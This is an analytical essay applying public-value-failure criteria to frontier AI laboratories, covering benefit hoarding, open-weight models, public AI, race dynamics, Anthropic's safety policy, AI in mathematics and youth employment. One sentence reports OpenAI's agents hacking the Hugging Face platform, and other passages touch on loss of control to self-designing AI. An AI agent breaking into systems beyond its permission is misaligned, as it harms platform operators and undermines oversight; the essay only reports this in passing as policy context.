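In November a British MP asked the foreign secretary whether he had talked to the US government about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), described regular talks about AI but did not say whether the pause had come up. The pause may well have been the right decision, but a company made it, and a member of parliament could not find out whether his own government had discussed it with the US.

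Public bodies can also be too close to the companies. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked a minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. She also objected that Matt Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Recusal might deal with individual decisions, but an agency that could support a research agenda different from the companies' should not have a chair who works for one of them.

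Elections are an imprecise way to influence what AI research pursues, because each voter has one vote to cover AI, taxes, schools and hospitals. Even a government elected with a strong mandate to regulate AI would have learned little about whether its voters wanted more work on climate models or on programming agents. Most of the world's people also have no vote in American elections.

Customers send more precise signals. If hospitals will pay for a reliable diagnostic model, a laboratory has a good reason to build one, and it will hear about the model's faults faster than any ministry would. But a bank that wants to automate its software can outbid a village that wants a nurse. Customers can choose only among products that already exist. Someone who dislikes a company's research priorities can switch to a rival, but the rival may well have the same ones. Public disapproval doesn't necessarily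 cost a company much either. One of Groves's interviewees, at a large technology company, said that five years of critical headlines had affected neither its share price nor its revenue.

Open debate is the best part of the defence. People in Britain and the US freely criticise AI companies. Within a month of METR's assessment, bloggers had scrutinised its estimates, Mowshowitz had backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and a parliamentary committee had demanded the full text. Debate has probably also changed what companies do. Sizov links Anthropic's decision on METR to a series of incidents with AI agents that had strengthened calls for independent checks.

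Frontier AI meets the deliberation half of the public sphere criterion fairly well, at least in democracies, although O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate the discussion. It does worse on collective action. Public argument has led to better safety checks and more disclosure, but there is little sign that it has changed which problems the laboratories choose to work on. People who want to argue about that choice don't know how the companies divide their computing power.

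## Are the benefits of frontier AI hoarded, and who else could supply them?

The public has little say in what the laboratories study, but it could still get a fair share of the results. Three of Bozeman's criteria concern whether it does: benefit hoarding, scarcity of providers and imperfect monopoly. No published study appears to apply these criteria, or those about public influence, to the frontier laboratories.

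### What counts as hoarding

Benefit hoarding applies only to what Bozeman calls "equity goods", which a society should normally distribute freely and fairly. A critic therefore has to show that people broadly agree everyone should have a benefit, and that someone is keeping others from it.

High profits don't show that a company is hoarding benefits or that no one else could supply them. The maker of a hit video game may earn billions, but no one is entitled to a video game. A clinic that treats only its donors' families hoards care even if it makes no profit.

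Control over AI could become hoarding if it kept people from economic opportunity or health care, since most Americans in Bozeman's survey supported access to both. Few people would claim a right to the newest chatbot itself. The public also has a claim because it helped to make the technology. Public grants paid for early research on neural networks, and companies trained their models on text that millions of people had put online. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) treats the public origin of this material as an ethical reason for governments to build AI. That origin is a better argument for giving the public some share of the benefits than for giving it any particular model.

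Companies could hoard money, access to models, research knowledge or computing power, and the evidence differs a good deal between the four.

### Money

Frontier companies now earn a great deal. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. That month Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recalled that people had talked in June of trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic.

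Bozeman argues that research can widen inequality, partly because many people own no stocks and new products may be too expensive for poorer families. In 2020, about 45% of Americans owned no stocks, so rising stock prices helped them indirectly or not at all. The point about ownership applies to AI companies, whose founders, staff and early investors hold much of the equity.

But competition limits how much the companies can keep. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that open-weight models will turn AI into a commodity, which people buy from whoever is cheapest. That would be disastrous for the companies' profit margins but good for their customers. Training a new model every few months is also expensive, which reduces how much of their revenue becomes profit.

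So the money is concentrated, but it isn't clear that anyone has captured something the public was meant to have. A government that dislikes the concentration can tax the money. Schneier and Sanders mention proposals for the US to take shares in the companies for a national wealth fund, or to pay taxpayers a dividend from the companies' revenue. Either would share the money without changing what the laboratories research.

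### Access to models

About 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft figures in IT之家's Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That is roughly a billion people, many of whom use it for free.

Open-weight models also make it hard for a company to keep its lead to itself. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each leading open-weight model trails by looking back to the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

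The gap between open and closed models has not steadily shrunk. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. As Raschka points out, a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier in private, so the lag behind the best model inside a company is probably longer than three months. That delay matters little to a student who wants help with algebra, but a bank could lose a lot if its attackers have a better model than its defenders.

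Free weights are also of little use to someone who can't run them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that large open models need costly computing, engineers and software before they do anything useful. Hosting companies run these models for users fairly cheaply, but they can change their terms or close.

Access differs most between countries. The table combines first-quarter data from Microsoft (2026) with second-quarter data from IT之家's report. "Global North" roughly means the richer countries.

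| Share of working-age people who used generative AI | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |

The gap between North and South grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although the ratio stayed at about 1.8 to 1. The gap between individual countries can be much wider. More than 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, while Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* found rates below 10% in some of the least developed countries.

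According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft estimates these figures by scaling anonymised activity on its own platforms up to each country's population, and coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. A person who asked a free chatbot one question also counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day, so the gap in benefits is probably wider than the gap in use.

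Income explains much of the pattern. In Microsoft's earlier study, the gap widened sharply in countries where GDP per person was below $20,000, and nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. They could not use the best models even if AI companies made them free. This is a serious failure to share the benefits of technology, but it is not hoarding, because AI companies did not cause most of it.

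Language is different because the laboratories can improve how well their models handle it. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, used AI less even after Microsoft adjusted for income and internet access. Microsoft also attributes part of Asia's rapid growth in early 2026 to models that had become better at Asian languages. Research choices can therefore change who benefits within months.

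### Research knowledge

Research knowledge is a public good in the economic sense, so a company that shares a method loses only its lead over competitors. Keeping methods secret is therefore more wasteful than keeping most other assets secret.

Google DeepMind already delays some papers for commercial reasons, and open-weight companies also withhold information. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. *Position* adds that companies rarely share the user feedback that helps them improve their models, and that OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and code, which shows that full openness is possible.

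Companies can reply that their lead pays for the research. Patents also reward research, but they give inventors a temporary monopoly only if they publish how the invention works. Trade secrets reward inventors without requiring them to publish. Rivals seem to catch up within months, but they may have found a different method or trained on the leader's output, so a similar score doesn't mean the leader's method has become public.

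Of the four, research knowledge is the most likely to count as hoarded, especially where public money paid for the groundwork or where the findings would help rivals make their systems safer. The case is unproven, though, because nobody appears to have shown that Americans broadly agree companies should publish their training methods.

### Computing power and the number of providers

Unlike knowledge, computing power can't be used by everyone at once, because a chip that is training one company's model can't train another's. The US and China together have 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft research reported by the Russian news site ИноСМИ in *Разрыв особенно велик* (2026). Data centres also stream films and store email, so this figure is only a rough guide to who can train a frontier model.

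Concentrated ownership of chips matters more for scarcity of providers than for benefit hoarding, because it determines who else could build a frontier model. A company doesn't hoard a public benefit just by buying a lot of chips. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) put the cost of a leading model at about $2 billion. They think that countries spending $30 million on a public model, or $500 million on a public data centre, cannot seriously compete with the leading laboratories.

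Whether there are too few providers depends on what is needed. Several providers offer general-purpose models. On September 1, the top four models on the index Mozilla used were closed and the next four were open, so a customer who disliked one company had other good options.

Far fewer providers serve people who bring in little revenue. Te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Māori people, has almost no commercial market, so a broadcaster in the far north of the country builds its own speech models. In East Africa, farmers can diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Mozilla rightly presents both as successes for open AI, and they also show that small groups are meeting needs that the largest companies have little reason to meet.

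Many small providers depend on larger companies to keep releasing weights. *Position* cites a report that Llama 4 will be the last in Meta's open family, and notes that Alibaba withdrew free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. Other companies have become more open, including a large American laboratory that Mozilla says returned to open weights last summer. Open weights are in good supply for now, but none of these companies has a duty to keep releasing them.

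### When a company withholds a dangerous model

Hoarding is hardest to judge when a company withholds a model because it is dangerous, such as one that is very good at finding flaws in software. The company may be both protecting public safety and hoarding a benefit.

Companies have restricted access in several ways. In a staged release, a company starts with a weaker version or a small group of users, then widens access as it learns about the risks. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake text. It released larger versions over nine months, ending with the full model after it found no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, to a few dozen organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of important software.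 In November it paused the release of its next frontier model.

Restricting access to a model doesn't always restrict its benefits. If a maintainer with access uses it to fix a flaw in a common web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a small hospital that runs unusual software gets no such help with that software, and may face attackers with similar tools before it has any of its own.

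Whether a company is hoarding a model's benefits also depends on whether it keeps using the model itself. If its staff use the model to build better products while everyone else waits, the company gains from the restriction, whatever its motive. The public also loses the benefit when nobody uses the model, but that isn't hoarding. The table lists facts that would help an outsider judge a particular case.

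| Question | Suggests protection | Suggests hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence of danger? | Independent testers confirm a specific danger | The company gives only a general warning |
| Who gets access? | People who can reduce the danger, at a price they can afford | The company's biggest customers |
| What does the company do with the model? | It limits its own use to safety work | It uses the model to extend its commercial lead |
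| What happens to harmless uses? | The company offers a safer version for them | The company withholds those too |
| When does the restriction end? | The company publishes conditions that others can check | The company sets no conditions, or changes them to suit itself |

No single answer settles whether a company is hoarding the benefits of its model. For example, it might have excellent evidence that the model is dangerous and still sell early access to the highest bidder. The public can often find out who has access, but only someone with inside access can see what the staff do with the model. Evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic could check this if their remit covered it.

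The case for withholding a model also weakens with time. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model scored as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds for an unreleased model, withholding it gives defenders about half a year to prepare. It may give them longer, because rivals can't learn from the output of a model they have never used. But once an equally capable open-weight model exists, attackers can download it, and withholding the original mainly keeps defenders from using it.

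### Public AI

If too few providers serve the public's needs, governments could become providers. Vincent and colleagues use "public AI" for models that the public can use and that public bodies fund, provide and govern. They describe three forms it could take:

- a "public option", which competes with private services as a public bank might
- a national agency, like a national health service
- library-like organisations that offer a range of models and help people use them.

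Schneier and Sanders list Switzerland, Spain and Singapore among the countries with public AI laboratories. A nonprofit, the Public AI Inference Utility, makes Switzerland's model, Apertus, available to anyone and runs it on computers that donors in several countries provide.

The main European project, OpenEuroLLM, shows how modest these efforts are. It brings together 20 institutions and has more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers. At the rate *Airbus for AI* uses, about $1.50 an hour, that time would cost around $15 million, less than 1% of the plan's cost estimate for a leading frontier model. *Position*, which argues for public AI, calls the project's models so far "unremarkable" in quality compared with the best open-weight families.

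*Airbus for AI* proposes to solve the problem of scale by pooling money. It follows the example of Airbus, which France and Germany started because no European firm could compete with Boeing alone. Countries such as Canada, Japan, Spain and the UK would each choose a national company or laboratory. Together these would form a Public AI Company to train models, share computing power and sell a single product. Each member would adapt the models to its country's languages and run them in its own data centres, perhaps as a regulated utility.

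The plan starts with ten people, who could build a first product in three months from existing open models, using about $150,000 of computing. Tan and colleagues don't say what a competitive laboratory would cost to run for ten years, which a finance minister would need to know. Even one $2 billion model a year would cost $20 billion over that period, not counting the cost of serving the models to users, and frontier companies release new models far more often than once a year.

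Inefficiency is the most common objection to public AI. *Airbus for AI* accepts much of it, and cites Gaia-X, Europe's troubled cloud-computing project, as an example of politics getting in the way of a useful product. It recommends starting with four laboratories rather than twenty, giving no country a permanent quota of the work, and planning how to close the company if it fails. *Position* replies that public institutions have also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. But Hubble could stay useful for decades, while a frontier model is out of date within months. Vincent and colleagues accept that people won't use a public model unless it is competitive.

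A public body could meet many of the needs that the market neglects without a frontier model. It could adapt an open-weight model for a neglected language, pay to run it for rural clinics, and train people to use it. That would cost far less than a new laboratory, though it would leave the public dependent on whoever releases the next good open-weight model.

### Nationalisation

Schneier and Sanders make a more drastic proposal. They think the US government should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide the companies will never make enough money. Researchers would work in something like national laboratories, supervised by Congress. Separate local or regional utilities would run the computers and charge regulated prices. The models could then be open and free of advertising and, in their view, could serve society better than a race to replace human workers.

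Schneier and Sanders don't say what it would cost the government to buy the companies. At the valuations discussed in June, each would cost about $1 trillion, five times the $200 billion they give for Congress's whole research and development portfolio. The companies would be much cheaper after a collapse, but the government would then have to pay for staff, chips and electricity, probably with less revenue. Anthropic's sales don't suggest that a collapse is close.

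Schneier and Sanders expect the companies to struggle partly because rivals give away models that are nearly as good. If so, the public could use those models without buying a laboratory, which also weakens the case for the proposal. Their best answer is that a collapse would scatter the companies' staff, who are valuable even if the shares are not.

They don't discuss abuse by the state, which is a more serious objection than inefficiency. A government that owned the most popular AI system could read citizens' conversations, favour its own party's views or cut off its critics. Local ownership of the computers would make such abuse harder, as would open weights that others could run. Supervision by Congress is a weaker safeguard, since Congress was already overseeing the National Security Agency when the agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls. Private ownership doesn't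 remove the danger, because governments can buy services from companies or order them to hand over data, but a company can at least challenge an order in court.

Public laboratories might also speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Schneier and Sanders expect the opposite, because one public programme could replace the rival training runs of two companies. This would slow the race only if the other laboratories slowed down too. Google would still be competing, and China might treat an American state laboratory as a weapons programme and spend more on its own. The Public AI Company would add another competitor by design. It might give middle-sized countries more control over the technology, but it seems unlikely to slow anyone down.

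### What should belong to government alone?

Most of the proposals for more providers leave room for private ones. Vincent and colleagues call public AI a complement to regulation, *Position* says public AI is not meant to replace private laboratories, and Schneier and Sanders expect that some private laboratories might survive nationalisation. A few people go further, including Charles Jennings, who argued in *Politico* in 2023 that nationalisation was the only way to control AI. But no society appears to have reached a consensus that only government should build frontier models, so the existence of private laboratories is not in itself an imperfect monopoly.

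The criterion fits some uses of AI better. Most people think that only the state should wage war or punish criminals, and American law generally bars companies from breaking into an attacker's computers, even in self-defence. A laboratory that sold attacks on foreign power grids to private customers would be doing something only a government should do. But a laboratory that sells software to an army is an ordinary supplier, as long as public officials decide how the army uses it.

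The hardest function to assign is deciding how much danger the public should accept. Private companies develop medicines, but in the US the Food and Drug Administration decides whether they can sell them. With frontier AI, the company that built a model usually decides whether to release it and who gets access if it's restricted. *Position* quotes a complaint that AI companies are "writing their own rules" for safety checks, and describes a proposal for four levels of assurance, the highest strict enough to support an international treaty. Private auditors could do much of the checking, as accountants do for company finances, but a public authority would have to set the standard and enforce it.

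The argument for giving government the final decision on dangerous models is strong, because the people who would bear the risk can't vote out a company's board. But leaving that decision to companies is not yet a clear case of imperfect monopoly, because a society must first have decided that the job belongs to government, as Americans have with approving medicines.

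## Does competition shorten the time horizon, and what does it treat as replaceable?

When a company decides for itself whether a model is safe to release, competition from rivals affects how long it can spend on the decision. Competition could therefore cause two of the failures on Bozeman's list. A company in a hurry has reasons to discount the distant future (a short time horizon) and to treat something distinctive that people share as replaceable by whatever the company can produce quickly (substitutability). No published study appears to apply either criterion to the frontier laboratories.

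### A race between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories have each built a powerful model. Each can release it now or test it for six more months. The market is worth $12 billion. If both laboratories choose the same timing, they split it equally, but if one releases first, it gets $10 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each untested release causes an expected $8 billion of harm, of which each laboratory bears $1 billion and everyone else bears $6 billion. These numbers are illustrative.

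| Choices | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A releases now, B tests | 9 | 1 | −6 |
| A tests, B releases now | 1 | 9 | −6 |
| Both release now | 4 | 4 | −12 |

Laboratory A does better by releasing now, whatever B does. It gets 9 instead of 6 if B tests, and 4 instead of 1 if B releases. B faces the same choice, so both release, and each gets 4 when it could have had 6 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public loses a lot, much more than the laboratories do, even if the people running both laboratories care about the long run.

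The result depends on the assumptions that testing prevents the harm, that being first is very valuable, that the laboratories escape most of the damage, and that they choose once and can't make a binding agreement. Testing would become the better choice, whatever the rival did, if a court made each laboratory pay more than $4 billion of the $8 billion in damage its own haste causes, or if the first laboratory to release got less than $7 billion of the market.

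The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed one, so a lead may not be worth much for long. But if a better model also helps its owner build the next one faster, a small lead could grow. Laboratories also release models repeatedly, so each could agree to keep testing as long as the others did. But each would need to see how carefully the others were testing, and companies keep much of this secret.

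### How fast the laboratories are moving

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. A company can develop and test several models at once, so we can't tell from the release dates how long each one was tested. But some harms take months to appear. If students learn less because they rely on a model, their teachers may not notice until the company has replaced it several times.

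The best evidence on the pace of research comes from Anthropic. In its November assessment, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

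To double overall progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much work.

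Cotra's range is roughly four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. But people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

A company can move fast and still consider effects decades away, so its speed doesn't prove that it has a short time horizon. But that speed does leave everyone else less time to respond. If the pace of progress has doubled, a parliament that needs two years to pass a law will pass it after what used to be four years of change.

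Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up progress. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. On November 10, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

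### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

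Kaplan's point fits the payoff table, where a laboratory that tests alone gets 1 instead of 4. But in the table two untested releases do twice as much harm as one, so the claim about a less safe world holds only if a careful company at the front makes its rivals safer, for instance by inventing safeguards that they copy or by persuading governments to require them. That may be true, but a company that wants to stay in front has an interest in believing it.

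On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Anthropic has long answered such criticism by saying that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better to have safety-minded companies at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

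Brinsa notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. His position is at least consistent, since a company in the payoff table would prefer a joint slowdown to a race but still refuse to slow down alone. But a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would say the same thing. In November, Anthropic paused the release of its next frontier model, which suggests that it will still accept some disadvantage by itself. Pausing a release is a smaller sacrifice than pausing training, though, because the company can keep using the model internally.

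The February decision is the best evidence that competition shortens horizons, because a company that had promised to put long-run safety first gave up the promise and named its competitors as a reason. But this is one company's case, and the others may have had shorter horizons to begin with. Governments share the failure because none requires the leading laboratories to slow down together, and companies that agreed among themselves to delay products could be breaking competition law.

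### Long-range research and the cost of delay

Laboratories and their investors do look beyond the next quarter. Google DeepMind spent years learning to predict the shapes of proteins, then gave away its predictions for about 200 million of them. Investors have paid for AI research through years of losses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses a future in which AI systems design their own successors, including the possible benefits to science and healthcare and the risk that people lose control. But the criterion concerns long-run *public* values, and a company can have a twenty-year plan for its own growth that gives those values little weight.

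Some people argue that slowing down would itself be short-sighted, because people would die as a result of the delay. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year. If AI would bring a good vaccine forward by a year, a pause that lost that year would lead to roughly a million more deaths. Any fair account of long-run public values has to count these deaths as well as those from an accident.

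The argument is strongest when AI research is what holds the vaccine back. If the slow part is testing a vaccine on thousands of people, delaying the next general-purpose model by six months may cause far fewer deaths than delaying the vaccine by six months. It is also often possible to delay one project while speeding up another. For example, a laboratory could postpone a more powerful model and assign more staff to using its present models for medicine. Finally, a postponed benefit usually still arrives, whereas some disasters are permanent, the most extreme being extinction.

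### Do similar models show short-sightedness?

Most leading models are transformers that companies first train to predict text and then train further with feedback and rewards. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) dispute that this was the natural course of technical progress. They describe an "insular development ecosystem" and "pathways not followed", and see today's models as products of particular business models, infrastructure and political priorities.

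Convergence can also be a sign of success. Nearly every airliner is a tube with two wings because that shape works. But light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power partly because the US Navy had already developed them for submarines. They were ready when power companies wanted to build, and other designs never got the same investment.

Both explanations probably apply to AI. Switzerland's public consortium also chose a transformer for Apertus, although it is under much less pressure than OpenAI to win customers this year, which suggests the design works well. But public and private laboratories use similar chips and software, which suit transformers, so a design that needs different hardware starts at a disadvantage. A company that spends two years on an unproven idea also risks falling two years behind, even if the idea would be better in ten years. Competition would therefore push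 laboratories towards the same design whether or not it was the best one, so we can't tell from convergence alone whether it is. Better evidence would be the share of computing power that each company gives to ideas it doesn't expect to be useful for at least five years, but the companies don't publish it.

Fletcher and Khan argue that how a company defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the aim of much frontier research, affects what people measure and what the company puts first. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind's definition refers to "most cognitive tasks". A laboratory that measures itself by economic value has a reason to choose problems that someone will soon pay it to solve, which will rarely include caring for a dying relative or keeping a small language alive.

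### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

*Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) explains that 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president in September to say they were very worried about the pace of AI. AI has since proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with many consequences for prime numbers. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) describes a mood of fascination mixed with unease.

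That month 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, also published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). It argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem almost always took a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can now produce the proof without anyone having had the idea, and companies often announce results before anyone has written them up properly or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that mass production of true-or-false answers could break the chain by which mathematicians teach one another.

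A childhood memory in Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, shows what people can learn from a problem they don't solve. Aged about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by listing cubes and taking the differences between them:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- Differences again: 6, 6

Gowers found that the same thing happens with any power. If you start with *n*th powers and keep taking differences, you reach a constant, *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove the theorem, but having played with difference sequences, Gowers understood them much better when teachers later covered them. Euler had proved the case of cubes over 200 years earlier, and anyone with a good library could have looked it up. So people can still learn from working on a problem that somebody has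 already solved. But a doctoral student may find it hard to spend three years on something a machine could finish in an afternoon.

If the common resource is the people who understand mathematics, computer-checked proofs are a poor replacement. If one generation of students doesn't learn a subject, nobody will be left to teach the next, even if the proofs stay on a server for a century. Money can't quickly undo that loss, so the substitutability criterion fits mathematics better than most things AI might displace.

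It is less clear that anyone is treating understanding as replaceable. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends machine proofs. He agrees that understanding is the true value of mathematics but calls it "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood, and the proof of one famous classification runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. On this view, machine proofs add to the results people can build on. Relying on a proof without fully understanding it is reasonable for any single theorem, but it is much riskier as a policy for the whole subject, because someone has to know enough to ask a good question or notice that a result doesn't apply.

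The other response, by M. Levent Doğan of LMU in Munich, puts much of the blame on universities, which have counted papers and citations for decades. Doğan writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. If that is right, people were already using papers as a substitute for understanding, and AI has made those papers very easy to produce.

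STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has changed its rules because its organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, each author can be named on at most five papers, which are public from the start. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video of a human author explaining the work. Under the STOC instructions, reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

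These rules require authors to show some understanding before their proof counts, which is close to the opposite of substitution. They have not solved the problem of volume. The previous two conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665, so reviewers probably have less time to understand each paper.

Other mathematicians are more hopeful. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. Daniel Litt's *The End of Mathematics* (2026) tells a story, not meant as a prediction, in which progress stalls even though AI is far better than people at mathematics. But a month later, his *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) offered a positive alternative in which universities and other institutions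 help people understand more as AI does more of the research.

Faster proofs could let a mathematician who would have spent two years checking a technical step spend them finding out why the result is true. But the time has to go to understanding, and at present a university can still reward that work less than it rewards another paper. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have traditionally received. This would make mathematicians more likely to spend the time on understanding, although a committee can check a proof much more easily than it can judge an explanation.

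Mathematics is at risk of a substitutability failure but has not clearly suffered one. The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days, which shows wide agreement among mathematicians, but society may not share the profession's values. The clearest sign of failure would be a government or university cutting the teaching of advanced mathematics because machines could do the proofs.

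### Test questions as a shared resource

The medallists also object that AI companies use mathematical problems as benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A test question wears out with use, and Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat good ones as a resource that progress in AI uses up. They give the usefulness of a question as

*d* = φ(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*)

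where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models and *z*, from 0 to 1, is how far developers or their models already know the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't separate them. If *z* is 0.5, the question has lost half its usefulness.

As models improve, only experts can write test questions that are hard enough, and each costs more than the last. Everyone who relies on honest scores benefits from a good test, but its maker captures only part of that benefit, so private companies will spend too little on it. Esposito and Zhang support the claim that such experts are scarce with data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI. The company benefits if people believe these experts are valuable.

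This is mainly an ordinary market failure, since a public body could pay for new questions and keep them secret until use. It would become a case of substitutability if developers let AI systems write and mark the tests in place of experts, assuming nothing would be lost. A model that marks another model's work may miss the same errors the other model does, and the score would then rise while those errors went unnoticed.

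## Does frontier AI threaten subsistence or narrow opportunity?

One of Bozeman's criteria for public value failure is a threat to people's subsistence or dignity, which an analyst can apply to AI narrowly or widely. The narrow reading covers livelihoods, working conditions and basic needs such as heating. A mathematics professor still gets a salary after a machine proves a theorem first, but many people would struggle to pay for rent and food if a machine did their work. The wide reading covers survival, because some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people.

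Progressive opportunity, a criterion Bozeman and Johnson added, concerns what people can make of their lives beyond subsistence. Nobody appears to have published an assessment of the frontier laboratories against either criterion, but economists and education researchers have collected evidence relevant to both.

### Jobs and pay

AI has not caused a general loss of jobs in the US, but young people are finding it harder to get into the occupations where AI is most useful. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

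Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The decline came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed.

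Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms, so high interest rates and earlier over-hiring by those firms can't easily explain all of it.
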